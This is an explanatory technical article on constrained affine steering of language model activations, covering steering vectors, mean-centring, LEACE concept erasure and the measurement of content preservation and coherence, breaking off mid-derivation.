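# Constrained affine steering of language models: changing a property of generated text while keeping its content

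## How a language model is steered through its activations

Steering a language model means changing its activations, the numbers it computes while generating text, to alter the text without retraining the model. An engineer might steer a model to write less toxic text, make a gloomy review cheerful, or answer in French. Affine steering multiplies the activations by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed offset as the model produces each word. A poorly chosen matrix and offset can change the target property but also damage other aspects of the text. Constrained methods therefore search for the matrix and offset that change the target property while disturbing everything else the least.

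### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a way that suits steering. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. Attention layers carry information from one token's vector to another's, and the layers between them work on each token separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts each vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

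The running vector is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far, and what one layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it. Its value for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state, and is written h. This vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

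Steering depends on that additive structure. If someone adds a vector to the residual stream at a middle layer, every later layer receives it as if an earlier layer had added it.

### Properties as directions

Choosing which vector to add is harder. Most methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that properties of a text correspond to directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) connect its popularity to an older finding that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". If so, adding a single gender vector to "king" gives a result near "queen", and the same vector should work for other pairs.

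Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, write the hypothesis as a formula. In slightly changed notation,

h = m + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

Here m is a vector that does not depend on the text, the v's are nearly perpendicular directions of length one, and each a is the amount of one property in this activation. Subtracting m from the activation h and taking the dot product with a property's direction v gives the amount of that property, a = (h − m)·v. Adding (a′ − a)v to h changes that amount from a to a chosen value a′.

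The evidence that properties correspond to linear directions in a model's activations is good for some properties and bad for others. Lee and colleagues list studies that found such directions for sentiment, toxicity, gender, truthfulness and translation between languages, which covers most of what people want to steer. They also list counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. So not every property has its own direction, and the claim that some do is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. Lee and colleagues argue that the question only makes sense for a particular model, layer, property and dataset. One of their examples is a model trained on the board game Othello, whose activations linearly encode which stones belong to the player about to move, rather than which are black or white. Linear classifiers were only 62 to 75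 percent accurate at telling black stones from white ones, but 99 percent accurate at telling which belonged to that player.

A classifier may find a property in the activations even if later layers do not use it, so moving the activations along the direction it found may not change the text. A direction found in one context, such as a prompt style or dataset, also often fails in another, which is the problem Karlekar and colleagues set out to solve.

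### Building a steering vector and adding it

The usual method is to run the model on two sets of texts, one with the property and one without, record the activations at a chosen layer, and subtract the second set's average from the first's. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, write the result as s = E[h | property present] − E[h | property absent], where E stands for the average. Variation that both sets share tends to cancel, and it cancels more completely when the texts come in matched pairs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, built a gender direction from at least 30 pairs, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", that differ in little except gender.

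Suppose an activation has only two entries. Two positive reviews have activations (4, 6) and (6, 6), and two negative ones have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so the steering vector towards positive sentiment is their difference, s = (3, 4). Adding it to the first negative review's activation changes (1, 3) to (4, 7). More generally, steering replaces an activation h with h + αs, where the number α is the steering strength. With α = 0.5, the same activation would become (2.5, 5). During generation, the vector is added inside the model before the remaining layers run. Methods differ in which tokens' activations they change.

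Intervening on activations slightly predates this recipe. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) set out to control the topic and sentiment of GPT-2's text without retraining the model. They attached a small attribute model, either a list of words or a one-layer classifier, which estimates how likely the text is to have the desired property. Before each new token, they computed a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the stored activations raises that estimate fastest. They took three to ten steps in that direction, then drew the token. On their own, these steps soon produce improbable nonsense. To limit this side effect, they added a second term that keeps the altered predictions close to those of the unaltered model.

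In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which needs no classifier or gradients and can work from a single pair of prompts. For example, they subtract the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiply the difference by a strength and add the result to the residual stream at one layer. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent. Users have to find both the strength and the layer by trial and error.

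Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, prompting changes its input, and steering changes its activations (*From Weights to Activations*, 2026). According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, leaves the weights unchanged, adds little computation at run time and can be combined with a prompt. Setting the steering strength to zero also restores the original model. Turner and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that steering might combine abilities that prompting may not. A model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may have no prompt that produces eloquent mathematics, because its training data contained none, but changing its activations might turn on both abilities at once. These arguments don't establish which approach works better, which has to be tested by experiment.

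### Affine maps and the zero point

Adding a vector is the simplest case of an affine map, f(h) = Wh + b, which multiplies the activation h by a matrix W and then adds a fixed offset b. The matrix can stretch, shrink, rotate or flatten the space, and the offset shifts every activation by the same amount. When steering only adds a vector, W is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and b is the added vector αs.

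Two other common interventions use the matrix. Let v be the steering vector rescaled to length one, which is (0.6, 0.8) in the example. Gaintseva and colleagues write the removal of a property as h − (h·v)v, which subtracts the part of h that lies along v. This is called projecting the direction out. Subtracting twice as much, h − 2(h·v)v, reflects h across the plane perpendicular to v and is meant to turn the property into its opposite.

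As written, both formulas put the zero point of the property at the origin, which gives badly wrong results in the example. Along v, the positive reviews average 7.8 and the negative ones 2.8, and the negative review (1, 3) scores 3.0. All of these are above zero, so even the negative reviews count as positive. Reflecting (1, 3) moves it to (−2.6, −1.8), which scores −3.0 and is further from the positive reviews than before.

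The offset repairs this. Put the zero point at the average of all four reviews, m = (3.5, 4), and the same review scores −2.3. Reflection now takes it to (3.76, 6.68), with a score of +2.3, on the positive side where it belongs. The general rule for removal and reflection is b = m − Wm, which leaves the average activation where it was. With I for the identity matrix and vvᵀ for the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector along v, the three operations are:

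| Operation | W | b | Where (1, 3) goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the steering vector, α = 1 | I | s | (4, 7) |
| Project the direction out | I − vvᵀ | (m·v)v | (2.38, 4.84) |
| Reflect across the plane | I − 2vvᵀ | 2(m·v)v | (3.76, 6.68) |

Real models have the same problem as the toy example. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) reports that activations typically sit away from the origin in a consistent direction, and that subtracting this displacement improves steering, though not at every layer. A linear map has a matrix but no offset, so it has to use the origin as its neutral point, wherever the data are centred.

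### The smallest change that meets a condition

Plain addition has side effects. When Turner and colleagues used it to detoxify OPT, an open model from Meta, the toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but the disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8 and the text became less relevant to its prompt. On the newer LLaMA-3 both the gain and the cost were much smaller. Constrained steering tries to buy the first kind of change with as little as possible of the second, and it does so by posing an optimisation problem:

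minimise E‖f(h) − h‖² over affine maps f, subject to a condition on the target property.

Constrained steering minimises the squared length of the change to the activations, averaged over a collection of texts, subject to a condition that defines what the steering must achieve. The condition alone is too easy to satisfy. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Representation Surgery* that setting every activation to zero makes any property undetectable, but also removes everything else the activation carried.

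Suppose the map must give positive and negative reviews the same average activation. For the four reviews, sending every activation to zero meets this condition with an average squared change of 36, and sending every activation to the overall average meets it with a change of 7.75. Projecting out the sentiment direction meets it with a change of 6.45 and keeps the remaining differences between reviews. (The method known as LEACE would find a slightly tilted projection, which lowers the change by less than a hundredth here.) Sending everything to the overall average looks better in this example than it would in a larger space, because the example has only two dimensions. In a space of several thousand, it would still erase the differences between reviews in every direction, while the projection would remove only one direction.

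Requiring equal averages suits someone who wants to remove the property, but that may be the wrong goal for toxicity. Singh and colleagues warn that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text might well produce more toxic text. They instead define steering as a one-sided map that moves activations of toxic text to where those of harmless text lie and leaves the harmless ones unchanged. If only the averages have to agree, the map that changes the activations least is the plain steering vector at full strength, also called mean matching. This result justifies the 2023 method after the fact.

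Researchers have since tried stricter conditions. Some concern covariances, which measure how the entries of an activation vary together or with a label. Some require the map to keep specified information while it removes the target. Others limit the size of the steered activation or require it to resemble the activations the model normally produces. Still others restrict only which tokens the map can change.

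### Why a small change in activations can be a large change in meaning

E‖f(h) − h‖² is the average squared distance between an activation h and its steered version f(h), and it doesn't directly measure changes in meaning. It is useful because it makes the problem solvable, often with an exact formula, and because an unchanged activation produces the same text. Using it to preserve content assumes that moving an activation a short way changes the text a little and moving it further changes the text more.

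In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) pose steering as the same kind of constrained problem, but they see no reason to use ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose someone steers the continuation of "He is my" from male to female. Ideally, probability moves from "father" to "mother", while the probability of "friend", which has no gender, stays the same. In their illustration, the shortest route by straight-line distance passes through a region where "friend" gains probability. They saw the same problem in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. Steering a verb towards its third-person form, from "maintain" to "maintains", gave a good deal of probability on the way to the unrelated word "to". They instead measure distance by how much the predicted probabilities change. Their theory covers only activations that feed directly into those probabilities,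 so it does not apply as it stands to the middle layers, where most steering happens.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations in earlier layers towards many different directions, keeping their length fixed, and observed the effect later in the model. Small rotations generally had little effect, but how far they could rotate an activation before the model responded depended heavily on the direction. When they measured the response by the shift in the model's predictions, the most and least sensitive directions differed by a factor of up to about 70. Squared distance does not account for this difference. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) similarly objects that steering in a straight line treats every direction and region of the space as equally valid, including regions that no natural text would reach.

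Even a map that provably changes the activations as little as its condition allows can therefore spoil the text, if the change lies along a sensitive direction. Only a check of the text itself can show whether the content has survived.

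## What it means to keep the content, and how it is measured

Content preservation is the degree to which steered text keeps the meaning of a stated reference text, except for any part the steering is allowed to change. Studies differ in which reference text they use and which part of the meaning they allow to change, so two papers can both report preserved content after measuring different things.

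### Keeping a sentence, an answer or an ability

In the strictest sense, the steered text must have the same meaning as a source sentence. Text style transfer, the task of rewriting a sentence to be, say, more polite or more cheerful, has this aim. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) requires everything outside the requested change to stay the same. One source sentence is "President of China lunches with Brazilian President". A more positive version in which the two presidents "strengthen important ties over lunch" passes despite the new wording, but a version in which the Chinese president "enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady" fails, although its wording is closer to the original.

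In most steering, the model answers a question or continues a prompt, so there is no source sentence to compare the output with. The obvious reference is what the same model would have written without steering, but that text can be wrong. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) gave a model a Chinese news item saying that the Nobel committee had given up trying to reach Bob Dylan. The unsteered model dismissed this accurate report as false, so a steered answer that kept the content would have kept the error. The reference can also vary, because if a program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, even two unsteered answers to the same prompt will differ. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes this variation.

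Preservation can also mean that the model keeps its abilities on tasks unrelated to the steering. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compares steered and unsteered models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and the MidSteer experiments check whether steering one concept affects unrelated ones. Such tests detect broad damage, but a multiple-choice answer is only a letter, so a model could keep its exam score while its longer answers drift off the subject or become incoherent.

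Coherence is separate from all of these. A text is coherent if it is fluent, well structured and free of repetition, whatever it means. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), a model asked for a single sentence described a sunset over the ocean. When steered towards the present tense, it wrote about a 25-year-old vegetarian. The new sentence is coherent but has nothing to do with the old one. A model can also keep the content and lose coherence, by giving the right answer and then repeating it until it reaches the length limit.

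### Four hard cases

Suppose steering turns "The horse is white" into "Le cheval est blanc". The meaning is the same, but the sentences share no words, so any measure that counts shared words would give a score of zero for keeping the content.

Whether a change of tense keeps the content is less clear-cut, because "She accepted that offer" and "She will accept that offer" make different claims. If keeping the content meant keeping exactly the same claim, every successful change of tense would count as a failure. An evaluator therefore has to allow the time of the event to change, and check that the person and the offer she accepts stay the same.

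When the property is sentiment, it can make up most of a text's meaning. Changing "The food was great" to "The food was terrible" reverses the claim, as intended, and keeps only the subject. A longer review has more to keep, such as the dishes, the prices and the waiter's name. The evaluator must decide whether a complaint about the price may become praise for it.

The last case is an inserted "not". "The horse is not white" has almost the same words as the original but contradicts it. This is a serious error if the steering was meant to make the text more formal. But the same edit can be a success if the goal was negative sentiment, as when "The food was good" becomes "The food was not good". A score computed from the two texts alone can't be right in both situations, so it must also depend on the requested change, which is Pauli and colleagues' main conclusion.

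### Similarity scores

The commonest measures nevertheless use only the two texts. One of them relies on an embedding model, which turns a whole sentence into a single vector. The similarity of two sentences is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Vectors that point the same way score 1, and perpendicular ones score 0. If the embedding model covers both languages, a translation can score highly without sharing a word with the original.

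This measure is bad at detecting an inserted "not". Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models rated the negation as closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored the two equally. One model gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.82 and the negation 0.94.

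Cao then repeated the test on a large benchmark of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. Even for pairs that people rated nearly equivalent, the embedding models put the negated sentence closer than the true partner almost a quarter of the time. For pairs one step less similar, they did so about half the time. Cao connects this to the field's rating scale, which mostly covers shared topic and detail and does not mention negation. Giving more weight to the vector entries that distinguish negations from paraphrases improved the results, but Cao recommends those weights only for tasks where negation matters.

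Longer sentences make the problem worse, because one word is a smaller part of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.96 between two long sentences that differ only in the words "very well", and a cosine of 0.98 after one of them is negated.

BERTScore compares texts token by token. A language model computes a vector for every token in its context. For each token of the reference text, the program finds the most similar token in the other text, and it averages these best matches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, which in simpler notation is

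R = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, êⱼ)

where the e's are the vectors of the reference's n tokens and the ê's those of the other text. This average is the recall, R. Doing the same in the other direction gives the precision, P, and the final score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

A rough calculation shows why adding "not" lowers the score so little. Suppose "The horse is not white" is compared with the reference "The horse is white", the four shared words match perfectly, and the best match for "not" scores 0.6. Recall is 1, precision is 4.6/5 = 0.92, and F1 is about 0.96. With twenty shared words instead of four, F1 rises to 0.99.

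BERTScore can stay high even when an edit reverses the meaning of a text. In *SITAR* (2026), a study of speech-recognition errors, deleting a single "not" from each of four transcripts left BERTScore between 0.95 and 0.99. Reversing whether someone would attend a meeting lowered the score slightly less than reversing a side remark about lunch. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) made controlled changes to reports on spinal scans. BERTScore fell by 6.6 percent for both a paraphrase and a reversed negation, and by 11.5 percent for superficial restructuring. Any cut-off strict enough to reject the reversed negation would therefore also reject the two harmless edits.

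The errors also tend to overstate how well meaning is preserved. In a test on simplified legal texts, *JUDGEBERT* (2025) found that BERTScore was higher than the human rating of preserved meaning in 82 percent of cases.

### How the scores compare with human judgement

A language model can also act as the judge. It receives the source text, the requested change and the rewritten text, and returns a rating, for instance from 1 to 5. Unlike a similarity score, this rating can take the requested change into account. In earlier comparisons, such ratings matched human ratings no better than similarity scores did, and Pauli and colleagues investigated why.

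They suspected that the test data was misleading. In most collections, the good rewrites happen to stay close to the source and the bad ones stray from it, so a score that only measures closeness looks accurate. They therefore built 500 examples across six kinds of rewriting, including sentiment, politeness and the removal of toxic language. Each source sentence had one rewrite that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another that stayed closer to the original wording but contained a planted error, such as a swapped name or an invented detail. Three people rated every example. The table gives the correlation of each measure with human ratings of content preservation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

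| Measure | Outputs of existing systems (average of five datasets) | New test set | New test set, sentiment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-embedding cosine | 0.62 | 0.01 | −0.50 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 | −0.38 |
| Llama 3 70B as judge | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

On sentiment, higher similarity scores went with worse content preservation. This is partly because the new examples deliberately combine close wording with errors, so the figures don't represent typical performance. They do show that the similarity scores did well on the older test sets for the wrong reason. Strongly steered text probably resembles the new test set more than the old ones, because strong steering changes a lot of wording whether or not the content survives.

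Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, got less favourable results for language-model judges. On English sentiment rewriting, GPT-4's content ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.42, compared with 0.54 for cosine similarity and 0.50 for BERTScore. GPT-4 did better on removing toxicity from English text, at 0.46 compared with 0.28 for cosine similarity and 0.21 for BERTScore, but it fell behind again in Hindi. All the rated texts were outputs of existing systems, and Pauli and colleagues would expect similarity scores to look good on that kind of data. The choice of judge also matters, since the small Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.24 on English sentiment.

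Pauli and colleagues also propose a cheaper measure that takes the requested change into account. They ask a language model how probable each token of the rewritten text is under three instructions: rewrite the source in the new style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. With pˢ, pᵖ and pʳ for these probabilities, the score is

C = (1/n) Σᵢ log max(pᵢˢ, pᵢᵖ, pᵢʳ)

A token lowers the score only if it is unlikely under all three instructions. A cheerful adjective is likely under the first, a synonym under the second and a copied name under the third, but an invented first lady is unlikely under all of them. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the measure's correlation with human ratings was 0.57 on the new test set, well above that of the similarity scores. On sentiment the correlation was close to zero, so this measure also failed when the property was part of the meaning.

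Researchers have also checked judges on steered text, though mostly for other qualities. In AxBench, a widely used steering benchmark, a judge rates whether the text expresses the target concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), AxBench's developers had five people each score 30 steered texts. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the people and 0.57 among the people, so the judge was about as good as another human rater, though human raters agree only moderately on this task. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports agreement of about 0.70 with a single annotator on 50 outputs. Neither check tested whether a steered answer still meant the same as the unsteered one.

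### Measuring coherence

Perplexity is the usual automatic measure of fluency. A language model reads the text and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. Perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable, not necessarily better. A model stuck in a loop writes text with very low perplexity, because after a few copies of a sentence the next copy is almost certain. A good sentence about an unusual subject can have high perplexity.

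Mukherjee and colleagues found almost no relation between GPT-2's perplexity and human fluency ratings, with correlations from −0.11 to 0.17 across two tasks and three languages. GPT-4's ratings correlated better with human ones on sentiment rewriting, at around 0.4, but only at about 0.16 on text with the toxicity removed. Counting repeated phrases is cruder than either method, but it reliably catches loops, which score well on perplexity.

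Judges of fluency are more reliable at the ends of the scale than in the middle. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two of the researchers checked a judge's ratings of 100 steered texts. They agreed with 55 percent of the middle fluency scores and at least 78 percent of the highest and lowest. They could see the judge's ratings before deciding, so agreement may be lower when people rate the texts independently. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), people rated fluency 0.33 points higher than the judge did on a scale from 0 to 2, and gave 77 percent of texts the top score.

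An automatic judge may be good enough for following a trend. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people on the emotional intensity and comprehensibility of text at increasing steering strengths. Automatic quality ratings closely followed the human ones, including the loss of clarity at high strengths. An evaluator can reasonably use a judge to find where coherence starts to fall, but has less reason to trust it to rank two slightly clumsy sentences.

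### Changing the language of an answer

Language is the property where preservation should be easiest to define, since everything except the language ought to stay. Srivastav tested this on seven models with between about 1 and 27 billion parameters, generating some 1.32 million texts. For each layer, he took the activations of thousands of sentences and their translations and found the direction d that best separated the two languages. He then steered with

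h′ = h + αΔd

where Δ is the average distance between the two languages along d. At α = 1, a typical activation moves from the average of one language to the average of the other. In one test of Qwen 3.5-2B, a small Chinese model, steering from English to Chinese made 99.4 percent of the characters Chinese. A random vector of the same length managed 2.7 percent, so the change came from the direction and not merely from the disturbance.

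To measure whether steering kept the meaning, Srivastav compared each steered answer with the same model's unsteered answer, using greedy decoding. He computed BERTScore for every pair and had a judge model rate 800 pairs from 0 to 4, without labeling which answer was steered. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.67, and some steered answers with high BERTScores differed from the unsteered answers on important facts.

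The study's best-looking figures, a target-language ratio of 0.968 and a preservation score of 3.22 out of 4, come from two different experiments, both steering Qwen 3.5-2B from Chinese to English. The figures cover only 18 answers, selected because the steering had worked and the text was not degenerate. The judge found the facts preserved in 13 of these (72 percent) and a contradiction in two. With so few cases, the true share of answers that preserve the facts could plausibly be anywhere from half to almost 90 percent. The ratio is also a loose measure for Chinese-to-English steering because it depends on how many characters are Chinese, so French or random Latin letters would also score well.

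The Bob Dylan example shows a factual failure. The unsteered Chinese answer disputed the news item but said that Dylan did win the 2016 Nobel Prize. When steered at one layer, the model wrote in fluent English that he "was never awarded" it.

The other experiment ran in the opposite direction, from English to Chinese, and measured whether the model could still answer 200 school science questions from ARC-Easy.

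| Condition | Reasoned in Chinese | Gave a valid answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Prompt asking for Chinese | 70.5% | 99% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98% | 87% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Under moderate steering, 174 responses contained a valid final answer, and 92.5 percent of those were correct. Srivastav concludes that much of the loss came from formatting rather than worse reasoning. That is plausible, but the 26 questions without a valid answer may have been harder than the rest, in which case the 92.5 percent overstates how well the steered model reasons. The gap between steering and prompting was not statistically significant. Strong steering had a perfect score for language but was useless, so reporting only the target property would have made it look like the best result.

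### Changing the emotion

Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, measured similarity as the steering got stronger. They had models respond to everyday scenarios once neutrally and once with a given emotion, and used the differences between the activations to build a vector for each of eight emotions. They then added α times the vector at the last layer while the model answered 80 new scenarios per emotion. GPT-4o scored the intensity of the emotion from 0 to 100. For meaning, they compared steered with unsteered answers in two ways: the cosine of their sentence embeddings, and a consistency score from GPT-4o. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

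| Strength | Emotion score | Embedding cosine | GPT-4o consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 69.5 | 1.000 | 100.0 |
| α = 5 | 72.5 | 0.918 | 90.6 |
| α = 10 | 76.2 | 0.887 | 86.9 |
| α = 50 | 84.2 | 0.801 | 76.8 |

The first row compares the unsteered answers with themselves, so its scores are necessarily perfect. Yong and colleagues drew tokens at random, so some of the fall from 1.000 to 0.918 must be ordinary variation. They don't report a comparison between two separate unsteered answers, which would show how much. The further fall between α = 5 and α = 50 is better evidence of steering's effect, because random variation affects both rows.

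That fall is hard to interpret. One of the scenarios describes a partner who has spent the couple's emergency savings without asking, and ends with the question "how do you feel inside?" The answer to that question is an emotion, so making it angrier changes the content in the ordinary sense. An embedding cosine cannot distinguish this intended change from an invented detail about the savings. GPT-4o might be able to, but the human check that Yong and colleagues report covers only its emotion scores, which had an average correlation of 0.75 with people's. They conclude that moderate steering largely preserves meaning. Their figures are consistent with this, but establishing it would require a resampled baseline and human ratings of meaning.

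### Changing the tense

Klerings and colleagues give the most explicit definitions of success. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards a tense (past, present or future) or an aspect, the grammatical category that distinguishes "she drives" from "she is driving" and "she has driven". The tasks were to write any sentence, repeat a given sentence, or convert a sentence from one form to another by following examples. The same model then processed its finished text without steering, and linear classifiers determined the tense and aspect from its activations.

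Let N be the number of test prompts, S the set of outputs with the intended tense or aspect, and D the set of degenerate outputs. An output belongs to D if it has no verb or repeats itself beyond fixed limits, for instance if 30 percent or more of its two-word sequences are repeats. Finally, let S_F be the part of S in which the other property stayed the same, so that steering the tense left the aspect alone. The four measures are:

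- success = |S| / N
- degenerate rate = |D| / N
- efficacy = |S \ D| / N, the share of outputs that succeeded and are not degenerate
- selectivity = |S_F \ D| / N, the share that also kept the other property

Suppose 80 of 100 outputs have the right tense, and 10 of those 80 are degenerate. Success is 80 percent and efficacy is 70 percent. If the aspect stays the same in 40 of the remaining 70, selectivity is 40 percent.

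When the models could write any sentence, efficacy for tense reached 94 percent for Llama and 96 percent for Qwen. Aspect was harder to steer, at 66 and 51 percent. When the prompt called for a different form from the steering target, results ranged from 18 to 73 percent. Selectivity averaged below 50 percent even though the activation directions for tense and aspect were almost perpendicular, so perpendicular directions evidently do not guarantee that only one property of the text will change.

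None of the four measures covers the subject of the sentence. The output in which a vegetarian replaced the sunset therefore counts as a full success. So does an output from the repetition task, where steering towards the past turned "He has thought about this" into "He had not thought about anything else". That output is fluent and has the right tense, but it makes a different claim.

Klerings and colleagues noticed the problem when reading the outputs, and added BERTScore to compare steered with unsteered text. The score averaged 0.56 when the model could write any sentence, 0.69 for repetition and 0.77 for conversion. The 0.56 is hard to call a failure, since a request for a random sentence specifies no content to keep. The other two tasks provide a source sentence, so a change of subject is plainly an error.

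### Property, meaning and coherence at every strength

A sound evaluation therefore needs separate scores for at least the target property, meaning and coherence at each steering strength, including zero. *Steerable by Design* (2026) shows that the target-property score can be misleading on its own. In one of its tests, which used a plain difference-of-means vector on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, doubling the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82 but lowered a combined score for fluency and instruction-following from 1.01 to 0.25. At a strength of 4, the combined score was 0.04, yet the concept score was still rising because the judge was detecting words related to the concept in unintelligible text.

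AxBench combines its ratings for concept (c), instruction (i) and fluency (f), each from 0 to 2, into their harmonic mean, 3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or zero if any rating is zero. A strong concept score therefore can't make up for broken text, as it could in a simple average. But a drop in the combined score doesn't show which rating fell. The score also doesn't measure whether the content was preserved, because a completely different answer to the same question can get full marks for following the instruction. *From Stories to Features* (2026) uses the same combined score but also reports its parts, and compares each steered response with an unsteered response to the same prompt. It keeps the results for every steering strength instead of selecting the best one for each concept.

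The ratings also have to be independent of one another. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), the fluency judge sees only the text, not the prompt, the strength or the layer, and is told to ignore whether the concept is present. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* tells its human raters to disregard grammar and repetition when they score the concept. It also includes a text that repeats one sentence three times, which a careful rater must give zero for fluency.

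Meaning needs the most care of the three. The judge's instructions should state the intended change so that it penalises only other changes, and people should check a sample of its ratings. If the model samples its tokens, the evaluation should also compare unsteered answers to the same prompt with each other. If pairs of unsteered answers score 0.93 on average, a steered answer that scores 0.92 against an unsteered one has lost almost no meaning to the steering.

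## The smallest affine change that moves a property

An engineer has to choose the steering map before there is any text to score for the target property, meaning or coherence, so the condition on the map has to be a condition on recorded activations. The best-understood conditions require the map to give the same average, or the same average and covariance, to activations from texts with the property and activations from texts without it. In each case, a formula gives the map that meets the condition while changing the activations least.

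### Linear guardedness

Let x be an activation from the collection and z its label, which is 1 if the text has the property and 0 if it does not. A linear classifier computes a score w·x + c and predicts the label from it. The activations linearly guard the property if no such classifier does better than a constant guess, which gives every activation the same score:

min over w and c of E[L(w·x + c, z)] = min over c of E[L(c, z)]

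L is the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. It must be convex in the score, as squared error and logistic loss are. The idea comes from *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), which defines guardedness as the inability of a given family of classifiers to predict a concept.

This condition holds exactly when both groups have the same average activation. Suppose they do, and call that average μ. The classifier's average score is then w·μ + c for both groups. With a convex loss, its average loss over each group is at least the loss at that score, so guessing w·μ + c every time does at least as well as the classifier. If the averages differ, an activation's position along the line between them correlates with the label, and a simple regression on it beats a constant.

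The cross-covariance of activations and labels expresses the same thing. If a share p of the activations have the label 1, and the two groups have averages μ₁ and μ₀, then

Σxz = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

This is the steering vector times a constant, so it is zero exactly when the averages are equal. For the four reviews in the earlier example, with the steering vector (3, 4), it is (0.75, 1).

A linear classifier can sometimes still predict a guarded property, although people often describe guardedness as making this impossible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have equal averages for texts with and without the property and still be informative, if the test is how well it ranks pairs of examples. Suppose every text without the property scores 0, while nine in ten texts with it score 1 and the tenth scores −9. Both averages are 0, so the property is guarded. But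 a text with the property outranks one without it 90 percent of the time, and with groups of equal size a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 95 percent of the texts correctly. The theorem does not cover accuracy because accuracy is not a convex loss.

Two further limits matter for steering. First, the averages agree on the texts used to fit the map but may agree only roughly on new texts. Second, the later layers of a language model are not linear classifiers, so they may still use a property that no linear classifier can detect. *Log-linear Guardedness* proves that, under certain assumptions, a binary classifier built on guarded activations, such as a sentiment classifier, cannot leak the erased concept through its predictions. But it also finds that the protection is limited even for log-linear classifiers.

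### LEACE

Many maps make the two averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that does so with the smallest average squared change to the activations. Gaintseva and colleagues give its matrix A and offset b as

A = I − W⁺(WΣxz)(WΣxz)⁺W

b = E[x] − A·E[x]

W = (Σ^½)⁺

Here W is the whitening matrix, Σ is the covariance of all the activations together, and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse where one exists and gives zero in directions where the activations do not vary.

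The formula is easiest to follow from right to left, as a series of operations on the difference between an activation and the overall average:

1. Multiply by W, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and have no correlations.
2. Multiply by (WΣxz)(WΣxz)⁺, which keeps only the part along the property's direction in the rescaled space.
3. Multiply by W⁺, which undoes the rescaling.
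4. Subtract the result from the original activation.

The offset b keeps the overall average where it was, by the same rule that repaired projection and reflection earlier.

It isn't obvious why whitening should give the smallest change. With a single yes-or-no property, the answer is short. Write s for the steering vector and m for the overall average. To bring the two averages together, the map can subtract a multiple of s from each activation:

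f(x) = x − (g·(x − m))s

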